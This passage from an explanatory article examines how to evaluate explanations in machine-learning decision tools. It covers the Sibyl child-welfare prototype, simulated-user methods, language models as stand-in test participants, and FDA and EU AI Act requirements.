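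In interviews, the screeners said they wanted to know why the model gave each score, how much each factor mattered, and what could change about a child to lower the risk. The model can't show what would lower the risk, because it learned which factors accompany removal from home, not which ones cause it.

Such requests are a weak guide to what will help. Zytek (2025), in *Systems for Usable Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis on this and later projects, warns that people struggle to imagine using information they have never had. They can also ignore any extra feature, so they have little reason to turn one down and tend to agree politely in feedback sessions. Zytek recommends first watching people work, then giving them tasks to do with the tool.

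Even so, conversation alone was enough to persuade the researchers to drop one feature from the decision tool, a page of similar past cases that they had expected to build trust. The screeners objected that their profession discourages deciding one family's case by its resemblance to another's, because this can lead to bias and self-fulfilling prophecies. Similar cases have shown promise as explanations in medicine, so a team that relied on published results might have kept the page.

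### What confused the screeners

The researchers tested a working prototype with 12 data scientists and social scientists, then with 13 screeners. Each person saw up to seven cases, which combined real reports from the public with invented data about the family. Two screeners shared their screens on a video call, and the rest gave written comments. The main explanation was a list of factors with SHAP scores shown as coloured bars.

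| What confused people | Example | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Too many factors | Over 400 in the list, many with almost no effect | Ten factors by default, with an option to see all |
| Overlapping factors | The child's age, plus a separate entry for each age group | One entry, with the contributions added together |
| True and false values | "Child has siblings: False" | "Child does not have siblings" |

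The researchers had already labelled contributions with the screeners' own terms, "risk" and "protective", instead of "positive" and "negative", because a positive contribution raises the risk score, which is a bad sign for the child. They later added a view that lists the two kinds side by side.

Better wording couldn't fix everything. One screener couldn't imagine why missing birth dates for two parents would count as protective. In MIT News' *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers*, Zytek says that three earlier reports of abuse may *lower* a child's score, because the explanation compares the child with others in the database, who on average have had more. A screener who saw this might reject a correct score. Showing the average beside the child's own figure would help, and a later version of Sibyl has an option to do so.

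These changes all make the explanation easier to read, but some also move it further from what the model calculated. Adding up the contributions of overlapping factors does little harm. Hiding a factor because it looks strange could conceal a fault in the model, as could the constraints that made the insulin tool's explanations look sensible. Zytek's thesis leaves open when such editing is acceptable. A reasonable rule is to simplify what users see but keep the unedited explanation for developers, who should investigate anything that looks strange before they hide it.

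Testing with colleagues or other stand-ins can help find confusing labels, but it can't measure how much the intended users will rely on the tool. The 12 non-experts said they used the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46% of cases, compared with 16% for the screeners. One non-expert had no idea what was going on in a case and deferred to the model completely.

Thinking aloud can also distort results. In the experiment with photographs of meals, it changed which explanation people preferred, so prototype sessions are better for finding misreadings than for choosing between designs.

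### How far did Sibyl's testing go?

Screeners found the list of factors helpful in 92% of their case reviews. The figure was 16% for a page where they could change factors and see how the score changed, and 21% for a page about past cases with the same score. Nobody found a ranking of the model's most important factors helpful. The screeners had earlier said that such general information might be more useful for training than for making decisions, so a feature that doesn't help on the decision screen may still be worth keeping elsewhere.

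These results don't show that the list improved decisions. The family data were invented, so the cases had no known outcomes, and no group saw the score without explanations. The most common reason screeners gave for trusting the model was that its score matched their own intuition, but both could be wrong.

In 2021, the researchers planned to measure Sibyl's effect on decisions with real cases before putting it into use. Zytek's 2025 thesis includes no evaluation of any tool in live use. Sibyl's rollout had stalled because nobody had committed to maintaining it. The researchers had built the interface in React, a programming framework that the county's IT staff didn't know, and Zytek thinks a version in Tableau, a common charting program, might have been easier to launch. A team can avoid this problem by asking during the first interviews who will maintain the tool.

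### Can software stand in for users?

Before recruiting people for an experiment, a team can check whether an explanation contains the information it is supposed to convey. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, propose a method called SimEvals, which has three steps:

1. Choose a question with a known answer, and collect many cases that contain exactly what a user would see.
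2. Train a machine learning model to answer the question from that material. This model is the simulated user.
3. Test it on new cases, then repeat the process with other explanations and with none.

The researchers compared simulated users with people on three questions. The human results for the first question came from Hase and Bansal's tests with students. For the other two, the researchers recruited 20 Mechanical Turk workers for each display.

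| Question | Explanation | Simulated users correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will the model predict? | LIME | 100% | 82% |
| | Anchors (a rule that is enough to settle the prediction) | 94% | 76% |
| | None | 89% | 71% |
| Would raising this input raise the prediction? | LIME | 99.7% | 69% |
| | SHAP | 65% | 41% |
| | None | 60% | 49% |
| Did someone fill gaps in the training data with the average? | SHAP | 100% | 67% |
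| | LIME | 76% | 48% |
| | None | 67% | 41% |

When one explanation gave simulated users a large advantage, people also did better with it. The best method depended on the question, which is a good reason to run the check with simulated users instead of choosing the most popular method. But people scored far below the simulated users even with the best explanations. A bad result is therefore more informative than a good one, because it indicates that the explanation lacks information people need, while a good result doesn't show that people will use the information it contains.

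All three questions are about the model. The method is less suited to decisions, where an explanation may help only by drawing attention to something already on the screen. A simulated user reads everything, so it would not show this benefit. The fraud team's disappointing results with simulated users would have been a poor reason, on their own, to abandon the panel.

Designers can also use simulated users to look for new designs. Martin and colleagues removed the order's data from the fraud display and left only the score and the explanation of six inputs. The simulated users' regret hardly changed with TreeInterpreter (from 7.1% to 7.2%) but rose with LIME (from 10.3% to 15.2%). A much shorter screen might therefore save analysts time without losing much information, at least with TreeInterpreter. But the analysts told the researchers that all the inputs were somewhat important for judging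 that an order was genuine, so they might not accept a screen with only six.

### Language models as test participants

A language model can play the part of a user without any training on the task. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, notes that language models can give surprisingly human answers, but concludes that simulation can't yet replace tests with people, whose biases also affect their decisions. Language models have improved greatly since then, but that doesn't necessarily make them better substitutes for people. In the experiment on spotting AI-written posts, the language model that played the reader did far better than real people with the same hints, and a simulated user that is too good at the task can make even unhelpful explanations look useful.

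Training a simulator on real decisions works better, but Shu and colleagues needed over 21,000 of them. In 64% of comparisons between two explanations of the same post, their simulator picked the one that had helped people more, when guessing would have scored 50%. This rose to 72% when the explanations' success rates differed by at least 25 percentage points. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because the human ranking was unreliable, with only about four judgments per explanation. A simulator like this could narrow twenty candidate explanations to five, but it couldn't reliably choose between the last two.

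Language models also make mistakes when they grade explanations. Zytek used one to check whether written explanations matched the SHAP scores behind them. It marked a correct sentence about a mushroom as inaccurate, and Zytek speculates that safety training had made it cautious about poisonous mushrooms. It also seems to have marked phrases such as "the larger file size" as wrong because it had no information about the sizes of other files. A team that uses a language model as a grader should compare a sample of its grades with a person's.

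### What should the experiment decide?

A controlled experiment on past cases is the first stage that can show whether a feature improves decisions. It needs a group that sees only the predictions, enough wrong predictions, and a realistic penalty for each kind of mistake. The team should also write down in advance which result would make it drop the feature.

A sensible rule is to keep a feature on the decision screen if it reduces the total harm from errors, or if it saves time without increasing that harm by more than an agreed amount. If the test results are unclear, showing the prediction alone is a better default, because explanations take time to read and can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

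Zytek suggests that if people feel they need explanations to do their job, respect for them may be reason enough to provide one. This argument is somewhat persuasive, especially for professionals who must answer for their decisions. A team could adopt a more generous rule and offer the explanation on request, as long as the experiment showed no sign that it leads people to accept more errors.

### Do formal experiments miss what matters?

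Some of Sibyl's creators later came to doubt formal user studies. In *Lessons from Usable ML Deployments and Application to Wind Turbine Monitoring*, Zytek, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that such studies take up users' time, often outside working hours, and can't capture everything that affects a real decision. They prefer to release the tool and track performance figures that the organization already uses.

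Their example is a tool that predicts when the brake pads on a wind turbine will wear out. Engineers must decide whether to send technicians up the turbine, which is expensive and can be dangerous. The researchers considered three measures:

- Total time that turbines are out of service. This is closest to what the company cares about, but many other things affect it.
- Brake pad failures, compared with the number of inspections. Only about one failure a month occurs across all the turbines.
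- The share of alerts that engineers investigate further. The researchers thought this was the most promising, because it is practical to track.

They planned to collect data for one to three months and compare it with similar periods in the past.

The researchers are right that an experiment can't show whether people will still read an explanation after six months of daily use, but their plan would have had trouble showing whether the explanations helped. If failures average one a month, a three-month period would have none about 5% of the time by chance, so even a period with no failures would be only modest evidence. The share of alerts that engineers investigate measures agreement with the tool, and it would rise if explanations made false alarms more convincing, so the team would also need to record what the technicians found. If the team introduces a new model and its explanations at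 the same time, a comparison with the past can't separate their effects.

Zytek's thesis reports a simulated case study of the turbine tool instead of the live evaluation, so it remains unclear how well this approach works in practice.

Live measures can't replace the experiment, because serious model errors are usually too rare. Suppose a department reviews 200 cases a week and the model is wrong in 20. To detect reliably that an explanation lowers error recovery from 40% to 30%, the department would need about 710 wrong predictions, split between people who see the explanation and people who don't. That would take 36 weeks. In an experiment where half of the predictions are wrong, about 1,420 past cases would be enough. (Both figures treat every decision as independent, so the real numbers would be somewhat higher.)

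### Silent running and the live pilot

In silent running, or shadow deployment, the tool processes live cases but staff don't see the output. The team can measure how often the model is wrong on current cases and use that rate to recalculate the results of its experiment. The team can also read a sample of explanations before users do. In the fraud project, this check would have revealed how little LIME's explanations varied. For Sibyl, it could have shown how often missing birth dates ranked among the top factors.

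Some errors go undetected at this stage. If screeners dismiss a report, they may never learn whether the child was in danger, so the team can't tell whether a low score was right. Experts can review a sample of those cases, but they will sometimes be wrong too.

A live pilot should begin with a few users and compare those who see the explanation with those who see only the prediction. The team can record how often people open the explanation, how long they take, when they override the model and how those cases turn out. It should also agree in advance on a limit that would end the pilot, such as a certain number of serious errors that users accepted after reading an explanation.

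The supervisors who worked with Zytek objected to a trial that would give only half of the screeners the tool, because the others would miss potentially valuable information. This objection would be strong if the tool were known to help, but explanations have sometimes made decisions worse, so the screeners without them may be better off. A staggered rollout, in which every team eventually gets the feature but in random order, should satisfy most people. The teams still waiting serve as the comparison group.

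Employees who understand both the work and machine learning can make all of these stages easier. Zytek and Wang's team call them "bridges", and examples include the social scientists in the child welfare project and the data analysts at the wind farm operator. They can try early versions and explain users' needs to developers. However, they know more about models than most users do, so a display that makes sense to them still needs testing with other users.

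### Which published advice has evidence behind it?

Many teams start from published guidelines instead of experiments. Three of the best known come from Microsoft, Google and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Microsoft published 18 guidelines for human-AI interaction in 2019. Its researchers had 49 design practitioners apply them to 20 popular products, such as navigation apps and voice assistants. The study showed that designers could understand the guidelines and find examples of them, but it did not show that following them leads to better decisions by users. Google's *People + AI Guidebook* draws largely on the experience of product teams. It recommends helping users trust a system to the right degree, and testing whether to show a model's confidence rather than showing it by default.

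NIST set out four principles of explainable AI in 2021. A system should give reasons for its outputs, its users should be able to understand them, the reasons should correctly reflect how the system works, and the system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when its confidence in its output is high enough. NIST derived these principles from existing research and public comments, not from a test of tools that follow them.

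| Advice | Source | What experiments have found |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear why the system did what it did | Microsoft, NIST | Many tests, with little average benefit beyond the prediction |
| Make clear how well the system performs | Microsoft | Mixed: a sentence about accuracy helped people spot fake reviews, but made no clear difference when they predicted incomes |
| Decide whether to show confidence, and test it | Google | Confidence scores can raise accuracy, but make people more likely to accept confident mistakes |
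| Make explanations correct about the model | NIST | Incorrect explanations reduce understanding, but correct ones don't guarantee it |
| Give users the part of an explanation they need, not all of it | Google | Mostly judgment: Sibyl's screeners wanted fewer factors, but nobody measured the effect on their decisions |
| Recognize cases outside the system's limits | NIST | Promising: warnings about odd apartments and a known confusion between woodpeckers helped people |

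The best-supported advice concerns a system's limits. Explaining each output, which is the advice designers follow most eagerly, has done poorly in tests. The guidelines are still useful as checklists for a first design, and Google's advice to test confidence displays applies equally to explanations.

### What do regulators require?

None of the main rules and standards requires proof that an explanation improves decisions. The rules and standards for medical devices come closest because they call for user testing, but that testing is about safety.

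The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Its 2016 guidance on human factors recommends that manufacturers watch at least 15 people from each group of intended users perform critical tasks, where a mistake could cause serious harm. Fifteen people are enough to reveal many problems. If a display confuses one user in ten, there is a 79% chance that it will confuse at least one of the 15. But 15 people are far too few to measure a modest change in error recovery, and the guidance doesn't call for a comparison group without the explanation. Manufacturers who follow IEC 62366-1, an international standard with a similar aim, identify mistakes that users could make, test designs during development, and evaluate the final interface for safety.

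Some decision-support software is exempt from device regulation altogether. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 29, explains the four conditions that the law sets for an exemption. The software must:

1. Not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces.
2. Work with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. Support a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
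4. Enable that professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

A melanoma tool like Chanda's analyses images, so it would be a device no matter how good its explanations were. For software that works from patient records, the fourth condition can determine whether it is a device. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, which patients the data came from, how well the algorithm performed in clinical studies, and anything missing or unexpected in the current patient's data. It also advises against overloading the reader with information. The FDA considers that software for urgent decisions doesn't meet the condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review.

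This guidance isn't binding, and developers can meet the condition in other ways. Its list is more sensible than a demand for SHAP scores because it includes what the software leaves out and where it may fail. But the rule assumes that people who can review the basis for a recommendation won't rely too much on the recommendation, and experiments have often contradicted this. An explanation can help a tool avoid device regulation even if nobody has tested whether clinicians use the explanation to catch errors.

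The FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on January 7, according to a law firm's summary, Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026). The January 29 guidance still refers readers to an international document with the same title as the withdrawn guidance.

DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline, covers how researchers should report early live trials of AI decision support in medicine. It has 17 items specific to AI, and researchers who follow it report details such as how often users agreed with the tool, why they departed from its advice, what errors occurred and how usable the tool was. A study can follow the guideline fully even if an explanation didn't help users. It would still make a good checklist for the live pilot, including outside medicine.

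The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough that the organizations using them can interpret their output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires providers to design each system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, stay aware of the risk of over-reliance, interpret its output and override it. Providers might use explanations to meet both requirements, but neither article specifies an experiment to run or an improvement in decisions that they must show.

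These two articles don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, including many medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The online retailer's fraud tool would probably be exempt from both articles, since the Act excludes financial fraud detection from its credit-scoring category.

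If a company puts a high-risk tool on the market before the relevant date, the rules will apply to that tool only if the company later makes significant changes to its design. Tools for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.
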